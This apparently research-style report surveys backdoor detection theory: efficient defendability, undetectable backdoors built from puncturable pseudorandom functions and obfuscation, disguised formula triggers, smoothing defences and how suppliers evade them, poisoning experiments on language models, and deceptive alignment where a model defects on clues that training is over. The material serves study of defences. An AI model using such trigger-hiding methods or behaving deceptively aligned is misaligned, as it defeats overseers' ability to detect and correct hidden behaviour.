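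Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detector running in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ. The upper bound on ε is needed because the threshold theorem rules out defence against large trigger regions, even with unlimited time.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. To lose at most 1% of games, for example, the defender learns 922 hypotheses from separate samples and combines them by vote. With α and β both set to 1/1,200, each hypothesis mispredicts a random input with probability at most 1/600. By the same calculation as before, prediction errors cause losses in at most 0.5% of games, and contaminated samples in at most another 0.5%. Since the learner needs only polynomially many examples, a small enough ε keeps contaminated samples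 rare.

### Defence without learning

The converse fails, at least if programs can consult a random oracle, an imaginary public device that returns a fixed random bit for each query. Each n-bit key K defines a function f_K that, on input x, returns the oracle's answer to K followed by x. These functions form a class of size 2^n.

No polynomial-time algorithm can learn a typical f_K. The values the algorithm has seen give no information about the others, and a fast algorithm has too few possible outputs for one of them to come close to the function by luck. Any fixed hypothesis agrees with a typical f_K on about half of the inputs. The proof covers even algorithms that run for 1.5^n steps.

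Yet defence is trivial. Any two of the functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so when D is uniform, an attacker who has to stay within ε of the base function cannot switch to another one. The proof extends this to every D that could matter, so the defender wins by accepting every input.

This defence is unsatisfying because there is no attack to defend against. Christiano and colleagues therefore enlarge the class by allowing each function one exceptional input, which the function's description lists along with the corresponding output. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor by making x* the exception. The defender reads the description and rejects the submitted input if it is the exception. Learning remains infeasible because a learner sees only examples, not the description.

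A fixed random table could replace the oracle, but it would take exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough to build a class with short, fast programs that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees are a more natural case in which reading the function's description works better than learning the function.

### Puncturable pseudorandom functions

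For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, neither learning the function nor reading the circuit is enough to recognise a trigger. The proof needs a base function whose value at one input is impossible to predict, even for someone who can compute the function at every other input.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions P_K, one for each secret key K. When K is chosen at random, no polynomial-time algorithm that can only query P_K can distinguish it from a truly random function with more than negligible advantage. The family is puncturable if anyone who has K can choose any input x* and make a punctured key that computes P_K correctly on every input except x*. The value P_K(x*) must also be indistinguishable from a random bit to any polynomial-time algorithm that has x* and the punctured key but not K.

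Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a construction with this property in 1986. It uses a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed. K is the seed at the root of a binary tree. The generator is applied to the seed at each node, and each of the node's two children takes one half of the output as its seed. To evaluate P_K on x, the algorithm follows the bits of x down the tree, left for 0 and right for 1, and outputs the first bit of the seed it reaches at the end.

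The key punctured at x* = 101 contains only the seeds at the nodes 0, 11 and 100. The seed at 0 yields the function's values on the four inputs that begin with 0, the seed at 11 yields the values on 110 and 111, and the seed at 100 yields the value on 100. The key omits the seeds on the path to 101, so predicting the output at 101 would require breaking the generator. For n-bit inputs, the punctured key contains n seeds. With 128-bit inputs and seeds, it is 2,048 bytes long.

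A punctured key of this kind reveals x*, because x* is the only input on which the key does not work. The attacker therefore also needs obfuscation.

### A backdoor that no fast defender recognises

The attacker lets D be uniform, draws a random key K, and uses iO to obfuscate a circuit for P_K. The result is the base circuit C. After chance draws x*, the attacker punctures K there and obfuscates the following circuit to obtain C':

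C'(x) = 1 − P_K(x*) if x = x*, and the value from the punctured key if x ≠ x*.

The attacker computes the bit 1 − P_K(x*) beforehand and stores it in the circuit as a constant. C' differs from C only on x*, so ε = 2^-n.

The proof uses an intermediate circuit M, which is built like C' but stores the correct bit P_K(x*). A chain of comparisons leads from the honest pair to the backdoored one:

1. The pairs (C, x) and (C, x*) have the same distribution, because x and x* are both uniformly random inputs unrelated to C.
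2. The pairs (C, x*) and (M, x*) are computationally indistinguishable. M computes the same function as C, so iO hides the difference once padding has made the original circuits equal in size.
3. The pairs (M, x*) and (C', x*) are computationally indistinguishable because of the puncturing. Suppose some fast test told them apart. Given x*, the punctured key and a bit that is either P_K(x*) or a coin flip, one could build that bit into the circuit, obfuscate it and run the test. The correct bit always produces M, while a coin flip produces C' half the time. The test would thus distinguish P_K(x*) from a random bit with half its original advantage.

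Adding up the steps shows that every polynomial-time defender wins with probability at most negligibly above 1/2. This holds for a random key K, and for any given defender it also holds for some fixed key, since at least one key does at least as well for the attacker as the average.

If each step down the tree is one AES-128 encryption, with the current seed as the key, evaluating P_K on a 128-bit input takes 128 encryptions, or about 11.6 million gates. The punctured version needs slightly more, say 12 million before obfuscation. A count like the one for a million gates puts the VC dimension below 340 million. With ε = 2^-128, an unlimited defender would lose with probability less than 10^-28. Obfuscation doesn't change that figure, because the VC dimension depends on which functions are in the class, not on how they are written. A fast defender facing the same circuits would do about as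 well by guessing at random.

This result is stronger than the earlier one about obfuscated backdoors, which concerned an examiner who had never seen a trigger. In that setting, randomising the low-order bits of a suspicious input would disarm a trigger. Changing a bit of x* also moves the input out of the trigger region, but an examiner learns nothing from the change because the outputs of a pseudorandom function on neighbouring inputs are unrelated.

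### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions, which are enough to build the puncturable function. ARC suggests that a private puncturable function, whose punctured keys hide x*, might be enough instead. The defender must also be limited to polynomial time, as the threshold theorem shows.

The choice of base function matters more in practice. To show that a class is not efficiently defendable, the attacker needs only one bad family of functions in it. The family used here computes pseudorandom bits, unlike any model someone would commission to assess loans. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every polynomial-size circuit, but not detectors that exploit some regularity in the base function. ARC recounts that the 2022 paper on planting backdoors already contained one, which averages the model's output over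 random changes to the input and works if the base model is smooth.

For black-box access, Goldwasser and colleagues give an even simpler argument in the tax-office paper, which covers the case where the correct labels have no pattern. Querying a possibly corrupted model then helps no more than collecting random labelled examples, so repairing the model is no more efficient than learning a new one. White-box access could help the defender more, so the constructions use puncturing and iO to prevent this.

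The attacker must also be able to write the circuit directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. If training on such data installs a trigger test, the training procedure is a learning algorithm for that test. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure and recover the test with similar accuracy. A test that is too hard to learn therefore cannot be installed this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attacker's attempt to install a secret-key test built on a hard lattice problem and the defender's attempt to reconstruct it performed at chance level.

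Kaneko's defender starts with far more information than the defender in the game, who has one suspicious input and no labels marking which inputs are triggers. An attacker can make those labels very hard to collect by making triggers sparse. But the result rules out the puncturing attack for anyone who can only mislabel data, since that attack requires building and obfuscating a particular circuit.

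The defender struggles against the puncturing attack because it lacks the unpunctured key K. With K, it could win every game by evaluating P_K once on the submitted input and rejecting if the result differed from the circuit's output. A supplier could not easily deceive the client with a false key, because the client could check the key against the circuit on a few random inputs, and a wrong key would give a different output on about half of them. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose studying versions of the game in which the defender learns more about how the attacker constructed the function.

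## Reading the mechanism: decision trees, formulas and shallow circuits

The voting detector relearns a suspicious circuit's function from its outputs alone. A defender who has the model's full description can instead trace how it computes its output on the submitted input and check for anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. If secure obfuscation exists, no fast defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, so a mechanistic defence needs a model with a simpler structure. Decision trees are simple enough, but only partial results are known for formulas and shallow circuits.

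### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time. Evaluation starts at the root, goes left if the tested bit is 0 and right if it is 1, and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. The size of a tree is its number of leaves. Here, the depth of a leaf is the number of different bits that the tree tests on the way to it. The inputs that reach a leaf at depth D form a subcube, so a uniformly random input reaches that leaf with probability 2^-D.

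Suppose the base tree has at most s leaves and the defender accepts a probability δ of losing the game. The defender evaluates the tree once, on the submitted input, and rejects if the leaf it reaches contains a fraction δ/s of all inputs or less. Christiano and colleagues prove that this wins with probability at least 1 − δ if inputs are uniform and the attacker may change the output on fewer than a fraction δ²/s² of them. The proof has three steps:

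1. In an honest pair, the input is random. There are at most s leaves, so those that each contain at most δ/s of all inputs contain at most δ in total. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ.
2. In a backdoored pair, let the trigger x* reach a leaf at depth D in the base tree and a leaf at depth D* in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on x*, so they disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves. Such inputs make up at most a fraction ε of the total. But reaching both leaves fixes at most D + D* bits, so they also make up at least 2^-(D+D*). Hence D + D* ≥ log₂(1/ε).
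3. The attacker chose the base tree before chance drew x*, so x* probably reaches a shallow leaf there, as in step 1. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be deep, and the defender rejects.

Consider the lending policy a AND b. Its decision tree tests a and, if a is 1, tests b, so it has three leaves. Suppose x* has a = 0, so it reaches a refusal at depth 1 in the base tree. To approve x*, the attacker replaces that leaf with a chain of tests on 12 other bits. An input that differs from x* on any of these bits leaves the chain and is still refused, while x* matches on all 12 and reaches an approval at depth 13. The new tree has 15 leaves and changes the output on one input in 8,192.

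With s = 15 and δ = 0.2, the defender rejects leaves at depth 7 or more. The base tree has no leaf deeper than 2, so it never causes a false alarm, and the trigger's leaf is much deeper than 7. Rearranging the tests would hardly help the attacker, because D + D* ≥ 13 and D = 1, so every tree that changes so few inputs reaches x* at depth 12 or more.

For a tree with 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the depth limit is 17 and the guarantee covers regions no larger than a subcube that fixes 34 bits. For 1,000-bit inputs, the unlimited-time detector described earlier would give the same guarantee starting at about 25 fixed bits. The depth check is therefore weaker against more common triggers, but it takes almost no computing time.

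Learning was already enough to defend decision trees in polynomial time. Fast algorithms can learn small trees if they can choose their own inputs, and a defender who holds the tree can run it on any input. Nobody seems to know whether a fast algorithm can learn small trees from uniformly random examples alone. The algorithms that choose their inputs generally evaluate the tree at least linearly many times, while the depth check evaluates it once.

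### Why the inputs have to be uniform

Step 2 relies on the input bits being independent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant on large pieces of the input space, perhaps even without uniform inputs. The following example, worked out for this report, shows that the depth check itself can fail when the inputs are not uniform.

Let the base tree output the first bit. In half of all inputs, the first bit is 1 and the other 1,000 bits are random. In the other half, the first bit is 0 and exactly ten of the other bits, at random positions, are 1. For an x* from the second half, the attacker builds a tree that first tests whether the ten bits set in x* are all 1. It outputs 1 if they are and the first bit otherwise. This changes the output only on x*, which occurs with probability about 2 × 10^-24. The new tree has 21 leaves, and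 x* reaches one at depth 10. With δ = 1%, the defender rejects only at depth 12 or more, so it does not reject x*.

Measuring how often inputs reach the leaf, instead of its depth, doesn't help either. About one input in 2,000 reaches it, and the output 1 is correct for nearly all of these inputs.

### A formula in which no gate looks unusual

A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate, though input bits can appear many times. The obvious counterpart of the depth check is to measure how often a random input would produce the pair of bits entering each gate. The plain construction fails this check because its trigger test outputs 1 only on the trigger region.

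Thomas Read found a formula that passes. Write xy for x AND y, and ∨ for OR. The base formula is x_n x_(n−1), and the backdoored one is

(…((x_1 ∨ x_n x_2) x_2 ∨ x_n x_3) x_3 ∨ … ∨ x_n x_(n−1)) x_(n−1).

For n = 4, the backdoored formula is ((x_1 ∨ x_4 x_2) x_2 ∨ x_4 x_3) x_3. If x_3 = 0, both it and the base formula output 0. If x_3 = 1 and x_4 = 1, both output 1. If x_3 = 1 and x_4 = 0, the base formula outputs 0 and the backdoored one outputs x_1 x_2. The two therefore differ only on the input 1110.

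The table gives the probability, in sixteenths, that a random input produces each pair of bits at each gate. The last column gives the pair that the trigger produces.

| Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Pair on 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ = x_4 AND x_2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 01 |
| g₂ = x_1 OR g₁ | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| g₃ = g₂ AND x_2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| g₄ = x_4 AND x_3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 01 |
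| g₅ = g₃ OR g₄ | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| g₆ = g₅ AND x_3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |

No entry is below 2/16, or 1/8, and the same bound holds for every n. With n = 128, the trigger is one input in 2^128, yet every pattern of values at any single gate occurs on at least one input in eight. The trigger is hidden because x_n x_i often puts 1s on the same wires that carry the rare signal when x_n = 0.

Each of the bits x_2 to x_(n−1) adds three gates, so the disguised formula has 3(n − 2) gates and depth 2n − 3. The plain version, x_1 x_2 … x_(n−1) ∨ x_n x_(n−1), has n gates and depth about log₂ n. For n = 128, the disguised formula has 378 gates and depth 253, compared with 128 gates and depth 8 for the plain version.

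The extra depth is avoidable. In a variant worked out for this report, each block of neighbouring bits has a signal u that equals the block's last bit when x_n = 1 and the AND of the whole block when x_n = 0. For a block of one bit, u is the bit itself. A block L and the block R after it combine into

u = (u_L ∨ x_n r) u_R,

where r is the last bit of R. Read's formula is the case in which R is always a single bit. Combining blocks of roughly equal size takes the same 378 gates but only 15 levels. Some gates then have a pair that random inputs rarely produce, but the trigger does not produce it either. On the trigger, every gate still receives a pair with probability at least 1/8. Logarithmic depth therefore does not rescue the gate-by-gate check.

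### Rewriting the formula

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before checking it. For n = 4, multiplying out the inner bracket gives x_1 x_2 ∨ x_4 x_2. Multiplying out the rest gives

x_1 x_2 x_3 ∨ x_4 x_2 x_3 ∨ x_4 x_3.

The middle term is redundant because the last term is 1 whenever the middle term is 1. Removing it leaves x_1 x_2 x_3 ∨ x_4 x_3, which is the plain construction. On the trigger, the OR gate then receives a 1 from the first term and a 0 from the second, and no other input produces this pair.

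Read's formula stays short during this process because each step creates one redundant term, which the defender can delete. Other formulas grow exponentially. For example, multiplying out (a_1 ∨ b_1)(a_2 ∨ b_2)…(a_30 ∨ b_30) produces about a billion terms, none of them redundant.

A defender can use less computation by fixing one bit to its value in the suspicious input and simplifying. Setting x_n = 0 turns both Read's formula and the balanced variant into an AND of the remaining bits, which clearly outputs 1 only rarely. The defender can try this for each bit in turn. But a builder could replace x_n with a condition that depends on many bits, so that fixing any one of them simplifies the formula little. No general rewriting method is known, and ARC lists whether mechanistic defences exist among the open questions it would most like others to work on.

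### Constant depth

A circuit of depth d built from the two-input gates used so far can depend on at most 2^d input bits, which makes these gates unsuitable for studying constant depth. The usual definition allows AND and OR gates with any number of inputs and requires polynomial size. A subcube trigger adds very little to the size of such a circuit, because one AND gate can test for it and, if the output gate is an OR, feed directly into that gate.

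The main tool for these circuits is Fourier analysis. Write +1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. Every function of n bits is then a sum of products of input bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. For example,

x AND y = ½ + ½x + ½y − ½xy.

Each set of input bits has one coefficient, which measures how well the parity of those bits predicts the output. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1.

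Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan proved in 1993 that in a constant-depth circuit nearly all of this total comes from small sets. *On (not) computing the Mobius function using bounded depth circuits* (2011) gives a version with explicit constants. For a circuit with M gates and depth d, sets of more than t bits contribute at most

2M · 2^(−t^(1/d)/20).

*On the Pauli Spectrum of QAC0* (2023) outlines the resulting learning algorithm. The learner estimates the coefficients of all small sets from random examples, adds up the corresponding products and outputs the sign of the sum. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n.

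The same theorem gives a defence under uniform inputs. This derivation is the report's own. Let B be the number of sets of at most k bits, and let τ be the total squared weight of all larger sets in the base circuit. The defender draws N random inputs, runs the circuit on them and estimates the sum over small sets at the submitted input. It rejects if the sign of the estimate disagrees with the circuit's actual output. Three errors separate the estimate from the base circuit's output, which is +1 or −1:

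- Leaving out the large sets causes an average squared error of τ. At a random input, this error is therefore 1/2 or more with probability at most 4τ. The bound applies to x* because the attacker chose the base circuit before chance drew x*.
- Changing the output on a fraction ε of inputs moves each coefficient by at most 2ε, and so moves the sum at any input by at most 2εB. This is at most 1/4 if ε ≤ 1/(8B).
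- Random sampling causes an error of 1/4 or more with probability at most 16B/N.

Otherwise the total error is below 1, so the estimate has the same sign as the base circuit's output and exposes any change at x*. The defender loses with probability at most 4τ + 16B/N. The defender does not have to compute the B coefficients separately, because the sum is an average of the sampled outputs, each weighted according to the number of bits where that sample differs from the submitted input.

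For fixed depth and polynomial size, k needs to be only a power of log n, so B and the running time are quasi-polynomial. The trigger region must be correspondingly rare, and a region of one input in 2^n is easily rare enough. A puncturing attack on constant-depth circuits therefore could not be secure against quasi-polynomial-time defenders, although it might still be secure against polynomial-time ones.

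The defence is purely theoretical. For a circuit of depth 2 with 1,000 gates, reducing 4τ to 1% with the explicit bound requires k to be about 154,000, which is more than the number of inputs in most circuits. *Criticality of AC0 formulae* (2022) gives a sharper bound for formulas, where the weight of large sets falls exponentially in t instead of in t^(1/d). But with 1,000 input bits, even k = 5 makes B about 8 trillion.

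Better learning algorithms would help only up to a point. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Learning Constant-Depth Circuits in Malicious Noise Models*, note that the 1993 running time is essentially optimal under cryptographic assumptions, so a much faster defence would have to use a method other than learning. Their own algorithm takes about as long, and its error rate is at most 2η plus any small constant when an adversary replaces a fraction η of the examples. The defence here would still need triggers to be rare, because the attacker sees x* before building the backdoored circuit and might be able to arrange for x* to be among the remaining errors.

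Reducing the number of examples is more useful, because a smaller sample is less likely to include altered inputs. *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022) shows that polynomially many examples are enough to learn polynomial-size circuits of depth 2 to within a constant error, although the known running time is still longer. Combined with voting, this would defend against triggers that are only polynomially rare, but the defence would fail with constant probability.

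Fourier coefficients can also help a client remove a backdoor without recognising triggers. In the tax-office paper, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few input bits. Their method queries the suspicious model and produces a complete, clean model, whose distribution is nearly the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor. The attacker may choose the trigger, which the game does not allow. The method requires an assumption about the task, whereas the defences in this section assume only something about the model's structure.

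### Logarithmic depth

Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates with depth O(log n) compute exactly the functions that polynomial-size formulas compute. This class includes all constant-depth circuits, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace one large gate. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask whether the class is efficiently defendable under reasonable hardness assumptions. If it is, it would be the natural example they seek of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

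Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that circuits of logarithmic depth cannot be learned efficiently if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means finding x from x³ modulo N, where N is the product of two large unknown primes. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (Ding, Jain and Komargodski, August 2026) gives further grounds for believing that learning is hard. It constructs pseudorandom functions of logarithmic depth from any one of three standard assumptions: Learning With Errors, learning parity with noise, and the computational Diffie–Hellman assumption about certain groups. A learner that could predict such a function could distinguish it from a random one, so any one of these assumptions rules out efficient learning, even when the learner chooses the inputs.

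The puncturing attack's tree of seeds is too deep for this class because it has one level per input bit. Ding and colleagues use far fewer levels, with many more branches at each, and shorten the seed to the square root of its length at each level. This halves the logarithm of the seed's length, and with it the depth of the next step, so the whole tree is less than about twice as deep as its first step. Seeds near the bottom are too short for the usual security argument, so the proof uses a different argument there, one that does not depend on limits to computing power.

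The class could be hard to learn and still be defendable, because a defender can read the circuit, as in the earlier example of random functions with one listed exception. Showing that it is not defendable would also require an attack that hides the change in a circuit of logarithmic depth. The puncturing attack hides the change with indistinguishability obfuscation, which by definition keeps the output's size polynomial but does not limit its depth. ARC suggests using a private puncturable function instead, but this would work only if a circuit of logarithmic depth could evaluate the function with a punctured key.

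A proof that the class is defendable would need a detector that handles every way of rewriting a shallow formula, including the balanced version of Read's. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the question.

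## What the results mean for models produced by training

Obfuscation and puncturable pseudorandom functions make it possible, in theory, to build circuits whose triggers no efficient client can recognise. Concluding from this that nobody can find hidden behaviour in trained models requires three more premises, all of them doubtful: that training can produce such a trigger test, that an adversary chose the function, and that the client's safety depends on detecting the backdoor.

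### Installing a trigger test through labels

A supplier who writes a circuit by hand can include any trigger test, but an attacker who only contributes examples to someone else's training data has much less control. In the attacks that Kaneko studies, the trigger test T can influence training only through the labels and the choice of input distribution D. The attacker draws inputs independently from D and labels each input x with T(x). The model learns to give a chosen response when the label is 1 and to behave normally when it is 0. The architecture, initial weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on T.

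The short proof of Kaneko's theorem turns any training procedure that installs T into a learner for T:

1. Run the training procedure on a labelled sample.
2. To predict T(x) for a new input x, submit x to the trained model.
3. Predict 1 if the model gives the attacker's response, and 0 otherwise.

The prediction is wrong exactly when the backdoor fails, meaning that the model does not give the attacker's response to a trigger or gives it to a normal input. If the model fails on at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of normal inputs, the prediction is wrong on at most 5% of all inputs from D. A defender who runs the same procedure on a fresh labelled sample of the same size will therefore usually get an equally accurate copy of the trigger test.

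For the same reason, no efficient training procedure can install a pseudorandom function with a secret key through labels. Hiding the key elsewhere does not help the attacker, because a defender who sees everything the model receives can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights must have come from the labels. The proof also covers the preference data that developers use to fine-tune chat models, if an efficient algorithm could compute this data from the labelled examples.

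### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger test multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the products, reduced the sum modulo 1,024 and output 1 if the result was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the test only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them from labelled examples is a case of Learning With Rounding, which is closely related to Learning With Errors.

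The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with a fixed phrase. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify whether an input was a trigger. The table shows the range of accuracies on new inputs across the four models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Triggers in the training data | Easy test: attacker | Easy test: defender | Hard test: attacker | Hard test: defender |
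|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the easy test, the attacker and the defender improved together. On the hard test, neither did better than chance. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, but they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

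The hard test shows only what fine-tuning cannot do. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the cryptographic hardness of Learning With Rounding to apply, so Kaneko relies on the known difficulty of learning functions of this kind with gradient-based training. Half of all inputs in the test were triggers, whereas the triggers of a useful backdoor are rare.

Other experiments used more realistic triggers. In one, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k chosen strings. For every k from 1 to 10, the attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. The medians were equal or one step apart, on a scale where each step is roughly a factor of three. Kaneko also reproduced three published attacks. The attackers averaged 86% accuracy and the defenders 84% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was a writing style, and 90% and 88%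 when it was a statistical pattern of words.

### Where the defender would get labelled triggers

The defender's main difficulty is getting labelled examples of a rare trigger. If the triggers form a subcube that fixes 40 of 1,000 input bits, a defender with 20 random triggers could almost certainly identify the 40 bits and their values by noting which bits never change. Each of the other 960 bits has a 2^-19 chance of staying the same across all 20, so the chance that any of them does is about 0.2%. But finding those 20 triggers by random testing would take about 22 trillion inputs.

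A defender who has the model may be able to search for triggers more efficiently. Kaneko tried a published method that looks for text likely to produce the attacker's response, then labelled inputs by how the backdoored model responded to them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts had not reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples. The search also used the attacker's response as its target, and a real defender might not know that response.

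Even with enough labelled triggers, the theorem guarantees only that the trigger test can be reconstructed, not that anyone can tell whether a model has a backdoor. It also does not apply to attackers who write a trigger test directly into the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or craft training inputs that carry information about the key. The theorem is therefore useful to a laboratory that trains its own model on data from the web, but not to the bank, because the bank's supplier controls the weights, the random numbers and the training data.

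### Backdoors that researchers have trained

Backdoors installed by training can still be very persistent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

Persistent backdoors can still be detectable. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites work in which simple probes, linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detected sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An efficient detector would find no such trace of an obfuscated trigger test. However, the paper notes that this line of work assumes a conflict inside the model between its real aim and its stated behaviour.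 The probes might not detect a model without that conflict.

Trained triggers may also be built differently from the plain construction, which adds a separate trigger test. *Conditional misalignment* cites a study of backdoors that make a model switch languages. The attention heads that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language, so training seems to have reused existing parts of the network. Removing such a trigger test without damaging the model would be harder than setting one subcircuit's output to 0.

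### When nobody planted the behaviour

A model can behave differently in rare circumstances even if no attacker has tampered with it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) points out that modern training pipelines can produce such behaviour unintentionally, and *Conditional misalignment* describes models that learned it incidentally from their training data.

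ARC is concerned with an extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a system reasons about its training objective and deliberately performs well unless there are clues that it is no longer in training. ARC calls inputs containing such clues defection triggers. In its analogy, the deceptively aligned model corresponds to the backdoored circuit, and a defection trigger corresponds to a backdoor trigger. A robustly aligned model, which would keep behaving well, corresponds to the base circuit, and the training process corresponds to the attacker.

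The analogy between a planted backdoor and a deceptively aligned model is imperfect. One reason is that undetectability is defined by comparing an honest procedure with a dishonest one, whereas a deceptively aligned model comes from a single training procedure that nobody has tampered with. Repeating the training would expose a supplier who had planted a backdoor, but if the original training had produced a deceptively aligned model, repeating it would only produce the same model again.

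Modelling training as an attacker also requires deciding what the attacker may do. ARC explains that an attacker without restrictions always wins the game, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. Christiano and colleagues restrict the attacker by drawing the trigger at random. A defection trigger, however, depends on what the model accepts as evidence that training is over, so it is not random.

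The voting detector relearns the base function, and it works only if triggers are much rarer than one input in d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC thinks defection triggers would be this rare. If they were more common and the training set had on the order of d examples, they would come up during training, and training would correct the behaviour.

ARC nevertheless doubts that the detector would work in practice, because a model that learns the function from scratch could become deceptively aligned for the same reasons as the original. Other methods that replace a strange function with a more typical one may have the same weakness. Deliberately pursuing a goal could be a deeper and more general strategy than behaving as the developers want, in which case such methods might favour it.

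The impossibility theorem for circuits does not directly apply to trained models. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. It finds an informal counterpart of the theorem much more plausible, since people still struggle to understand how trained networks work. But an efficient algorithm may still be able to analyze a network that people find hard to understand, and better tools may make such networks easier to understand.

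### What access to training could add

In the puncturing attack, a defender who has the attacker's secret key wins every game. ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained could help a defender similarly. A developer can observe the data, every intermediate version of the model and every update, whereas the bank receives only the final weights.

It is not clear how to use this information. Unlike the key, the record of a large training run is enormous, and nothing guarantees that it contains an equally convenient test for triggers. ARC proposes studying the question through variants of the game:

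- The defender sees every step of the attacker's computation, as a developer can when training a model.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The attacker has to learn the base function from a dataset. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, this becomes the data-poisoning problem.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but the trigger has to satisfy a condition that is expensive to check. This may be closer to deceptive alignment, where a cautious model would wait for evidence that its developers could not easily fake.

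### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A client who only wants safe outputs may not need to detect a backdoor. The April 2025 version of *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) describes a generative task in which a defender can neutralise adversarial inputs, which an attacker crafts to mislead a model, but provably cannot detect them. This result is not about backdoors, but several methods for mitigating backdoors also work without detecting them.

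Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a supplier can make a backdoor survive further training by the client, which is the simplest defence. Their method converts any neural network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, whatever the client trains it to do. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. It contains enough redundancy that changing any single weight slightly leaves the output the same, so every gradient is zero. The client would, however, notice that training had no effect.

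The same paper proposes smoothing the model whenever the client uses it. Suppose that the model h takes n numbers and its output lies between −1 and 1. Instead of h(x), the client uses the average of h(x + t), where t is random noise that adds an independent normal number with standard deviation σ to each input. For every model h, however malicious, the smoothed outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most

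e√2 · r/σ ≈ 3.8r/σ.

A trigger that differs from the original input by much less than σ has almost no effect. The client can estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence from about 1,060 queries, regardless of n.

Smoothing also changes correct outputs. If inputs are spread uniformly over some region and the true labels change by at most L per unit of distance, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√n. In the paper's example, the original error is ε, L is n^(−3/4) and σ is εn^(1/4). The smoothed model's error is then at most 3ε, and changing its output by more than 1/4 requires moving the input by more than εn^(1/4)/15.4. With a 5% error and a million inputs, that distance is only about 0.1, while changing one input from 0 to 1 is a move of distance 1. At the same error, the guarantee covers such a change only when n reaches about nine billion. Smoothing may do better in practice,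 and the client can measure the loss of accuracy on test data.

A supplier who knows σ can plan for smoothing by using triggers further from the original input. The supplier can also make the model wrong throughout a neighbourhood, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out in the tax-office paper. Suppose a favoured applicant's application has 1,000 bits and the client smooths by flipping each bit with probability 1%. Nearly all the noisy copies are within 30 flips of the original. Testing whether an input is in this Hamming ball takes about 7,000 gates. The ball contains fewer than one input in 10^243, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. The smoothed model would still approve the application.

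### Asking somewhere else

The tax-office paper, which Goldwasser and colleagues presented at the theory conference STOC in June 2025, avoids this problem by querying the model at random points that need not be near the input, as in the earlier example of the faulty addition program. The same method works when the true label is the parity of some unknown subset of the input bits. To find the label of x, the client draws a random string u, queries the model at u and at x XOR u, and XORs the two answers.

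Each query on its own is uniformly random, whatever x is. If the model errs on 1% of inputs, the probability that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 2%. A majority vote over eleven choices of u is then wrong with probability less than 1 in 30 million. Even if the supplier chose x and knows the whole procedure, the model's answer at x has no special role in the result.

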